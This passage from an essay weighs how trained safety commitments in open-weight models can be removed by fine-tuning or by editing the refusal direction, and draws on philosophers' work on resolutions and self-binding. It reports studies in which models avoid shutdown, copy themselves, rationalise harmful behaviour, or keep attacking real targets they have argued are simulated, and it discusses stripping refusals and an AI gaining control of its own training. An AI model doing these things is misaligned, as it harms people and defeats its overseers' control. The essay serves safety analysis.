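Meta released two open-weight models in 2026. It told The Indian Express that it had evaluated the smaller one, released in August, under its own safety framework for open models (*Meta launches Muse Glimmer*, 2026). The larger, Muse Spark Open, has 816 billion weights and came out on October 15. Meta gave it extra safety training for use outside the company's controls, according to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). The experiments on tampering give little reason to expect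 such training to survive a deliberate attempt to remove it, though it may help users who don't modify the weights.

Meta's earlier *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covers a related model that Meta offered as a chat service. Tests without safeguards could not rule out a high chemical and biological risk, and Meta relied on its safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Muse Spark Open derives from a different version, so that finding may not apply to it, but for any open release the result without safeguards is the relevant one. It is unclear whether Meta fine-tuned either open model to be harmful as a test before releasing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

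A large model's size offers less protection against misuse than Tse and colleagues suggest. They argue that the risk lies mainly with well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes so much computing power and skill. However, Muse Spark Open can run on two Apple desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Fine-tuning it would take much more computing power, but once one group has done so, others can run the altered copy.

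### Fine-tuning on a company's servers

A company can also let customers fine-tune a model while keeping the weights to itself. As *A Few Steps Further* (2026) notes, the company can then control the later training as well. It can reject a training file, mix in safety examples, test the finished model, and delete it if it fails.

Qi and colleagues got past some of these checks in 2023. But the altered weights stay on the company's servers, so its filters and monitoring can keep working even after the model has lost its trained refusals. The company can also trace misuse to a paying customer.

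Providers may decide that a fine-tuning service isn't worth keeping, as OpenAI has. But in 2025, Murphy and colleagues also fine-tuned models from Google and Anthropic, so OpenAI's withdrawal removes only one of the services they used.

Small training runs largely escape regulation. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) notes that under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification is significant. Removing refusals, he notes, takes too little computing to qualify. A rough calculation supports this. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. If the ten-example run on Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, processed 25,000 tokens, it used about 10¹⁵ operations. Under the guidelines, one sign that a model is general-purpose is that its training used 10²³ operations, a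 hundred million times as many.

### The dispute over open release

The basic argument against releasing weights is that the developer can't take them back. Transformer concedes that people can also jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. But the companies behind those models can ban users who do it, while Meta can't enforce its acceptable use rules for Llama against anyone who already has the weights. Tse and colleagues, who generally favor openness, accept part of this argument. They hold that a capability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open model than in a closed one.

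Gomes replies that restricting downloads doesn't address the real weakness, because fine-tuning has also removed refusals from closed models such as GPT-3.5. The problem therefore extends to any model that customers can fine-tune. Gomes is right about the weights but underestimates the filters and bans that a hosting company can still use, and the argument applies to fewer models as companies withdraw fine-tuning access.

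In an argument that doesn't depend on fine-tuning, he also notes that most countries can't train advanced models, and that open weights let them adapt one without sending their data abroad. If they can't get such models openly, he expects demand to move to informal channels and to providers with less oversight. His evidence comes mainly from other restrictions, such as a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled chips. Weights are much easier to copy than chips are to smuggle, but evasion of chip controls doesn't show how many would-be attackers restricting weights would stop.

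Open weights also help defenders. Tse and colleagues point out that security teams can run the models on their own machines to look for vulnerabilities and respond to break-ins, without depending on a few companies. Safety research benefits too, since outsiders needed access to weights to find the refusal direction and to retest the claims for TAR.

Some supporters of open models worry most about concentrated power. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues in Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* that a small number of companies shouldn't control superintelligence. Yet Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, explains in TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons.

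Much of the disagreement is about what a particular release would add to the models people can already download. According to WXXI News, the latest International AI Safety Report puts open models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Withholding a model that is well ahead of the open ones could give defenders up to a year to fix the software flaws it can find, or to tighten the screening of DNA orders, before anyone can run a copy without refusals. If the model is no better than those already available, withholding it would do little to hinder attackers and would deprive legitimate users of some benefit.

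## What the asymmetry implies about weights as a place to keep commitments

A developer that publishes a model's weights also gives others the power to change the commitments trained into them. People have a related problem with their own resolutions, which they usually remain able to abandon. Philosophers and economists have long asked what makes a commitment hold anyway, and their answers help in judging how well a commitment can hold when it is stored in weights.

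### What a commitment has to do

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) starts with ordinary intentions. Someone who intends to see a film tonight treats the question as settled. She arranges dinner around it, tells a friend to meet her there and doesn't keep reconsidering it. If intentions didn't resist reconsideration, nobody could plan around them.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) applied the idea to artificial agents that have limited time to think. In their design, an agent's plans limit how much reasoning it has to do. A filter discards options that conflict with the current plan, but an override lets some of them through to be considered. An agent keeps reopening settled questions if the override is too sensitive, and keeps following a plan after the reasons for it no longer hold if the override isn't sensitive enough.

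In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Richard Holton defines a resolution as an intention that serves partly to defeat contrary inclinations the person expects to have. He distinguishes three ways a person can treat a resolution when tempted. *Revising* it means changing it. *Reconsidering* it means suspending it while thinking again, which under temptation often ends in revision. *Rehearsing* it means recalling it, and perhaps the reasons for it, without questioning it. On his account, willpower is the effort of refusing to reconsider.

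Holton draws on experiments by the psychologist Walter Mischel, who offered children one cookie now or two if they waited. Children who could see a reward did far worse at waiting, even when what they saw was the reward for waiting. Holton thinks the sight of the cookies made them reconsider.

Keeping a resolution isn't always sensible. Someone might resolve to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, then find after one day that the thirst is far worse than expected. Holton would call it stubborn to persist. He therefore counts only the unreasonable revision of a resolution as weakness of will. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2009 book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, quotes this definition.

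The economist Thomas Schelling was more interested in arrangements that work even when the will fails. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) discusses people who want to frustrate their own later preferences, and so put the alarm clock across the room or keep no liquor in the house. The standard example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. *Ulysses' will*, a paper on such constraints, classes them as self-control but not willpower.

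Jon Elster used the same story to explain political constitutions, then partly changed his mind. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip, who said that people in politics never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Elster finds this too strong, but closer to the truth than the view that constitutions are mainly a form of self-binding, and he points out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears.

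### Which of these a trained refusal resembles

In a conversation, a trained refusal works much like a person's resolution. The developer expects certain pressures and trains the model to withstand them. A user who argues with a refusal is asking the model to reconsider, and a model that restates its rule without reopening the question is doing something like rehearsal. A toxicologist with a good reason to ask about a poison needs the equivalent of an override. Developers have to decide how easy that override should be to trigger, and people who disguise harmful requests are trying to trigger it too.

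A safety commitment trained into a model's weights is more like the wax Ulysses put in his rowers' ears than the ropes that tied him to the mast. The developer, not the model, made the commitment beforehand, mainly with users in mind. The ropes held Ulysses because he couldn't reach the knots, but the developer can undo its own work at any time, and so can anyone else who gets the weights.

A model has no real counterpart to willpower when someone fine-tunes it. Temptation affects people through what they see and think about, and the most successful children in Mischel's experiments resisted temptation by looking away, singing or taking a nap. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples determine the change to the weights, and no reply from the model can prevent it. A model that keeps refusing can slow reinforcement learning, but the character-trained models that Khursheed and colleagues tested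 lasted only a little longer.

A developer might try to protect a commitment by adding a second one, training the model to value keeping its values. Holton's book similarly describes a human resolution as an intention to do something paired with an intention not to reconsider it. Alida Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, develops the objection that the second intention is as open to temptation as the first. The objection is at least as strong for a model, because both commitments are in the same weights and one training run can change both. In the experiment by Khursheed and colleagues, a constitution that told the model to follow its rules because the constitution assigned them did no more to protect the rule against causing harm than a bare list of rules did.

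Schelling, quoted in *A Nobel Winner Can Help You Keep Your Resolutions*, suggests protecting a resolution another way, by making failure do further damage. Breaking a New Year's resolution also hurts a person's confidence and spoils the year, or "at least one can try to make it so." SEAM attempts something similar in weights by making harmful fine-tuning ruin the model, though an attacker can avoid most of that damage by editing out the refusal direction instead.

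### An argument for relying on the holder

The experiments suggest an argument about what someone relies on when they trust a commitment in a model's weights:

1. A commitment protects the people who rely on it only as far as revoking it is costly for those who might want to.
2. That cost depends on what access each of them has.
3. Weights make revoking a commitment costly for someone who can only talk to the model, and cheap for someone who can train it.
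4. So anyone who relies on a commitment in the weights is relying on whoever holds the weights.

The first premise is too strong as it stands. An honest person may keep a promise that would cost nothing to break, and a company may leave a model's refusals alone because it has no reason to remove them. What matters is the cost compared with the gain. If revoking a commitment brings a gain b and costs c to carry out, and there is a probability p of detection followed by a penalty F, a party that cares only about money revokes it when

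b > c + pF.

Suppose a travel company promises customers that its booking assistant won't steer them toward hotels that pay a commission, and trains the assistant accordingly. Steering would earn the company $5,000. A fine-tuning job costs about $50, the average that Murphy and colleagues paid on commercial services, so the training does almost nothing to hold the company to its promise. If a contract adds a $40,000 penalty and the chance of detection is one in four, breaking the promise costs $10,050 on average, more than the company would earn. The penalty is no longer enough if the chance of detection falls below about 12%. The training still matters in this example because it stops hotels from using prompts to make the assistant recommend them.

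The second premise needs little defense, since prompting a model and training it require different access. The third premise's claim about training is well supported, at least for open models of small and medium size. Its claim about conversation is true only of some models, but the conclusion depends only on the claim about training. If users can also undo a commitment with little effort through conversation, people who rely on that commitment have to trust whoever holds the weights and also worry about every user.

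Relying on the holder of the weights means relying on their competence as well as their honesty. A developer could weaken a commitment by accident, since a few contrary examples were enough to do so in the experiment by Baines and colleagues. A customer who trusts a company's intentions therefore also has to trust its testing. Everyone with a copy of an open-weight model is a holder, so the public can rely on the commitment only in copies that nobody has altered.

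Weights are still a reasonable place for commitments meant to bind users. A company with millions of users and a few dozen people able to start a training run has good reason to put commitments where the users can't easily change them. Weights are a poor place for commitments meant to bind the company, because those few dozen people can change them with further training.

### Altered brains and replaced agents

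Human commitments also depend on a physical state that someone could change. Schelling mentions lobotomy, castration and drugs as ways of altering what a person wants. The objection is that if we still trust people's promises, the possibility of altering a model's weights shouldn't count against its commitments.

How cheaply and precisely a commitment can be removed matters more than whether it can be removed. No surgeon can remove one promise and leave the patient's memory, skills and manner intact, and an operation is hard to hide from the patient's family. A training run costing a few dollars can remove most of a model's refusals with little loss of general knowledge, and the model's owner can then run thousands of copies. If brain surgery were equally cheap, precise and private, we would probably want to know who had had access to a person's brain before relying on that person's promise.

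Ordinarily, a person who makes a promise also controls the brain that stores it. A model may state a commitment, but the company that controls its weights decides whether to preserve it.

A different objection is that fine-tuning replaces the agent, so the model that made the commitment never broke it. Schelling takes the same idea seriously for people. He writes that a lobotomy changes someone into "another individual", and that courts asked to annul a marriage have had to decide whether the patient was still the same person.

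States raise the same problem. SKEMA's *Ulysses Bound to His Mast* explains that France in 2026 counts as the same legal person as the France that signed the Montreux Convention in 1936, so its commitments survive changes of government and the deaths of everyone who agreed to them. This continuity is a legal convention, adopted because treaties would be of little use if each new government could say that somebody else had signed.

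The same reasoning suggests that the company should be the lasting party to a commitment about an AI system, because it can own property and answer for a breach. It also shows why the identity objection doesn't help anyone who relies on the model. A bank whose assistant starts leaking account details is no better off if the leak is attributed to a new agent. If a few training steps do create a new agent, the old agent's commitments last only until whoever holds the weights decides to replace it, so the objection leads to the same conclusion as the argument.

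Copying makes a model's identity even harder to define. The original weights may sit unaltered on one computer while a changed version runs on another, so a commitment can be intact in one copy and missing from the other. There may then be no single answer to whether "the model" kept its commitment, although there is still one to which file a company is running.

### Reasoning that a rule doesn't apply

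After harmful training, the character-trained models often reasoned that their rules didn't cover the request. This looks like what Holton calls reconsideration. If so, the commitment may still be there, and the training may only have made the model too ready to suspend it. Repair would then mean improving the model's reasoning, and it would be wrong to say that fine-tuning erases the commitment.

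Some evidence supports this. An instruction to reflect on safety restored refusals in the Qwen model that Kabir and Tiganj had altered, so the altered weights must still have been able to support them.

Other evidence suggests that the reasoning comes after the decision. Khursheed and colleagues cite two studies that point this way. Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on malicious examples that contained no reasoning. When they switched reasoning on, the models rationalized their misbehavior. The training can't have worked by teaching the models to argue their way around a rule, since it contained no arguments. Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a model toward a behavior, then put a constitution that opposed it in the prompt. They also found that the model's reasoning justified the behavior it had already learned.

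On Holton's account, someone who becomes convinced that the premise behind a resolution was false isn't weak-willed for dropping it, even if the conviction is unreasonable. He makes an exception for rationalizations triggered by the desires the resolution was meant to defeat. Khursheed and colleagues mention an incident in which a Claude model kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were simulated. The model may have misjudged the situation, which would be a factual error that left its rule intact. But if training had made it inclined to continue and the argument followed from that inclination, the rule had already lost its force.

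Reminders of the constitution did little in the experiments by Khursheed and colleagues, so for most of those requests, the model's reasoning probably couldn't have reached the opposite conclusion. After the same training, the original gpt-oss-20b often seemed to treat a seriously harmful request as a standard optimization problem. The rules learned in character training weren't much of a barrier, but the character-trained model still argued with them in its reasoning, which may help a monitor that reads it.

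Whether a commitment is erased or permanently suspended matters little to the argument about the holder, because whoever altered the weights can also leave out any instruction for the model to think again.

### Keeping a commitment open to correction

Being able to revise commitments easily is also useful, because training can put a bad commitment into a model as well as a good one. A model might refuse to discuss overdoses with nurses, or follow a rule that made sense last year but no longer does. The developer corrects such mistakes by changing the weights, which is also how an attacker removes good commitments.

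Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, distinguishes *authorized steerability*, which is how reliably a model's builders and legitimate users can get the behavior they intend, from *unauthorized steerability*, which is how well attackers can get behavior that the builders forbid. Safety requires high authorized steerability, so that people can stop a model or make it refuse, while security requires low unauthorized steerability. These requirements conflict because the same methods work for both groups, a problem Hoscilowicz calls the safety–security dilemma.

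His own experiment used only prompts. He gave Qwen3 models 76 scenarios designed to bring out behavior such as avoiding shutdown or copying themselves, each with one of two short endings. One ending stressed finishing the task without interruption, and the other required openness and compliance with human overrides. A judge model counted how often the replies proposed or endorsed the unwanted behavior.

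| Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights | Ending that favors the behavior | Ending that forbids it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60.0% | 25.4% | 34.7 points |
| Instruction-tuned | 81.7% | 2.8% | 78.9 points |

Training the model to follow instructions made it more responsive in both directions. The version that best obeyed an order to accept shutdown was also the most affected by an order to keep going. The test is small and scored automatically, but those limits alone are unlikely to explain differences this large. The two orders are equally easy to type, so the experiment distinguishes authorized from unauthorized users only by who is supposed to be typing.

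A gradient step also depends on the examples and the weights, not on who is running the fine-tuning or why. A tamper-resistant method therefore has to either separate good changes from bad ones by their content or, like spectral deformation, resist both.

The chapter on constitutions in Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* includes an old example of a commitment that nobody could correct. It quotes Spinoza on the Persian kings, who had no power to repeal laws once established. Spinoza's source is the sixth chapter of Daniel, where officials persuade King Darius to sign a decree that condemns Daniel to the lions. The king regrets it and spends the day looking for a way to save him. The officials' trick worked because the law was so tamper-resistant that even the king could not change it.

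Schelling raises similar worries about letting people bind themselves by law. The wrong self might act first and get legal protection for its power to keep liquor in the office. Someone who has arranged to pay a forfeit for smoking might learn that they are terminally ill and may as well smoke. Someone who gave up a driving license might need to drive in an emergency. Schelling asks whether we could design a way out of a commitment meant to be inescapable without letting people abuse it to defeat the commitment's original purpose, but he doesn't claim to have such a design.

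The conflict is milder for a developer that keeps an unprotected copy of the weights, because it can correct that copy and then publish a protected version. Its mistakes then persist only in versions it has already released. That is still a serious problem, because people who downloaded an earlier version couldn't repair it themselves, and some of them might be the first to discover the error. The unprotected copy would also be the main target for thieves.

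An escape route needs some test of who may use it. In an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, Krzysztof Pelc (2026), a professor of international relations, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, since the man who wants to be untied from the mast is the same man who ordered them to tie him there. The crew could at least remember which request came first. A model's weights contain no reliable record of which instructions came from whom, so any such test has to happen outside them, for example in a company's rules about who can start a training run.

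Developers could also train a model to support its own correction. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded openness to correction, among other beneficial traits. In a conversation, this trait might keep a model from arguing against being changed or misleading the people testing it. It gives no extra access to an attacker who has the weights, since that person can change the model whatever its attitude. But if the model believed anyone who claimed authority in a prompt, the trait would become another way to jailbreak it.

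In a 1992 article on the stability of intention, Bratman conjectured that designers of artificial planners may need a different account from the one he gave for humans, one that relies more fully on consequences. If so, there may be no ideal degree of stability to copy from people, and a developer would choose how firm to make each commitment by comparing the harm from wrongly abandoning it with the harm from wrongly keeping it. A rule against helping with biological weapons would be very firm, and a rule about discussing medicine much less so. Present methods don't let developers choose how firmly a commitment holds against someone who has the weights.

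### Other places to keep a commitment

Developers can also put a commitment in the instructions a model reads, in the software around it, in restrictions on who gets the weights, or in a document that other people can hold them to. These options differ in who can revise the commitment and whether anyone else would find out about the change.

| Where the commitment is kept | Who can revise it | What revision takes | Who could notice |
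|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on a company's servers | The company, and customers if it sells fine-tuning | A short training run | The company, and users if behavior changes visibly |
| Published weights | Anyone, in their own copy | A short training run or a direct edit | Anyone who can compare the copy with the original |
| System prompt | Whoever runs the model | Editing some text | Usually only whoever runs the model |
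| Provider-side classifiers | The provider | Changing a setting or retraining the classifier | The provider, and users whose requests it treats differently |
| Control of access to the weights | The provider, or a thief | One release or one theft | Everyone after a release, perhaps nobody after a theft |
| Published company policy | The company | Rewriting it, with some loss of trust | Anyone who has the earlier version |
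| Law | Legislatures and courts | A public procedure, often a long one | Anyone who follows it |

Commitments in a system prompt are the easiest to correct, because a company that discovers a mistake can fix it for everyone within minutes. They are also the easiest to lose. A system prompt is useful against people who can't edit it, but Dhoot and colleagues, who used one as a benchmark for how well a model could follow a written character, note that it gives no protection once someone removes it. Training the same character into the weights at least keeps it in place when a user starts without the prompt.

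Classifiers have a similar advantage, since a company can adjust them without retraining the model. But the company can also weaken them overnight, and outsiders would have trouble telling that from an improvement that reduced false alarms. They have to trust the company about its classifiers, just as they do about the weights.

Controlling access to the weights supports the other safeguards, because anyone with a private copy can run the model without any of those safeguards. Hoscilowicz considers withholding the weights the only widely used way currently to keep authorized steerability high while reducing unauthorized steerability.

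In principle, developers could release a model without giving up control by encrypting its weights. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, so people could run the model on their own machines without being able to read or usefully edit its weights. Hoscilowicz notes that this method is still orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation and widely considered impractical for large models.

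None of these measures binds the company itself. For that, someone else must be able to penalize it, and documents and law can give them that power. Schelling observes that the law enforces promises only when they are made to another party. He calls a promise to oneself a *vow*, which has no legal standing because the person who made it can always release themselves. A company's statement of what its model will never do can be close to a vow if no customer or regulator has a right to enforce it. If the same statement is in a contract, the other party may sue when the company breaks it.

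Schelling adds that enforcement needs someone with an interest in carrying it out. A lender will chase a borrower, but nobody has much reason to check whether a stranger did the push-ups he vowed to do. Many people would have an interest in a company keeping its model's safeguards, but few could tell whether it had. In the earlier example, the penalty deterred the travel company only if the chance of detection was high enough. Outside testing raises that chance, though a test can miss behavior that depends on a secret phrase. A company could also deposit a digital fingerprint of the weights with an auditor. The auditor could then detect any change to the file, but couldn't tell from the fingerprint what the change does.

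Laws are slow to change partly by design. Schelling gives the examples of requiring two readings of a bill and of waiting periods between announcing an intention and acting on it, both of which guard against impulsive decisions. A company could copy this by requiring a delay and a second approval before any training run meant to weaken a refusal. This would still allow corrections but make hasty or secret ones harder, as long as the company follows its own rules.

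These places work best in combination, with each commitment kept where the people it is meant to restrain can't change it. Weights and classifiers can restrain users, access controls can restrain people who want to modify the model, and contracts and law can restrain the company. A model's trained values are poor evidence of how the company itself will act, because the company can retrain the model.

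### Agreements with AI systems

Some researchers propose making deals with AI systems whose goals differ from ours. The system would cooperate, or reveal that its goals are misaligned, in return for something it wants. Dhoot and colleagues build on Thornley and MacAskill's (2026) proposal to train AI systems to be averse to risk in money and other resources, because such systems would choose a modest, reliable payment over a small chance of seizing far more.

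The mathematics shows how much depends on that trait. Dhoot and colleagues use an attitude to risk under which a gamble X is worth the same to the system as a guaranteed payment of

CE = −(1/α) ln E[e^(−αX)],

where E is the average over outcomes and α, which they set at 0.01 per dollar, measures the aversion to risk. A coin flip for $100 is then worth about $38. Suppose rebellion has a 50% chance of bringing in a billion dollars and otherwise brings nothing. The average in the formula is almost exactly 0.5, so the gamble is worth about $69, and raising the prize to a trillion wouldn't change that. To a system that is neutral about risk, the same gamble is worth $500 million.

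The deal therefore costs $70 only while the trait lasts. If later training removes the trait, by accident or by design, the price of cooperation becomes about seven million times higher. Dhoot and colleagues didn't test whether the trait survives further training against it, and asking the model about the trait may not reveal that it's gone.

The developer has good reason to preserve the trait, so the main dangers are careless training and outsiders with the weights. A third possibility is that an AI system gains control of its own training, or its successor's, and so becomes the holder of the weights. Dhoot and colleagues cite as an advantage of their version of risk aversion that it is plausibly *reflectively stable*, meaning that a system with this attitude would have no reason to want a different one. If so, this stability would help with the third danger in a way that tamper resistance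 might not, but it would not stop a human who wants to remove the trait.

A company's promise to an AI system is harder to secure. Suppose a company promises to pay a system next year for cooperating now. Schelling notes that the person who receives a promise can always release the person who made it. A company that can retrain the system can train it to release the company from the promise, or to stop wanting the payment. The system's later consent would then be poor evidence that the company had treated it fairly.

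Schelling's remarks on bets suggest a partial remedy. When someone loses a bet with friends that he would give up cigarettes, the friends may not collect, so Schelling mentions handing the money to a third party. A company could place the payment with an independent trustee, along with an unaltered copy of the weights from the day of the agreement. If the current model later waived the payment, the trustee could ask the earlier copy whether it would have done the same. This assumes that a model's answers about its own preferences are informative, which many of the experiments give reason to doubt. It would also require a trustee whom the company couldn't replace, and courts willing to enforce an agreement that benefits something that can't sue.
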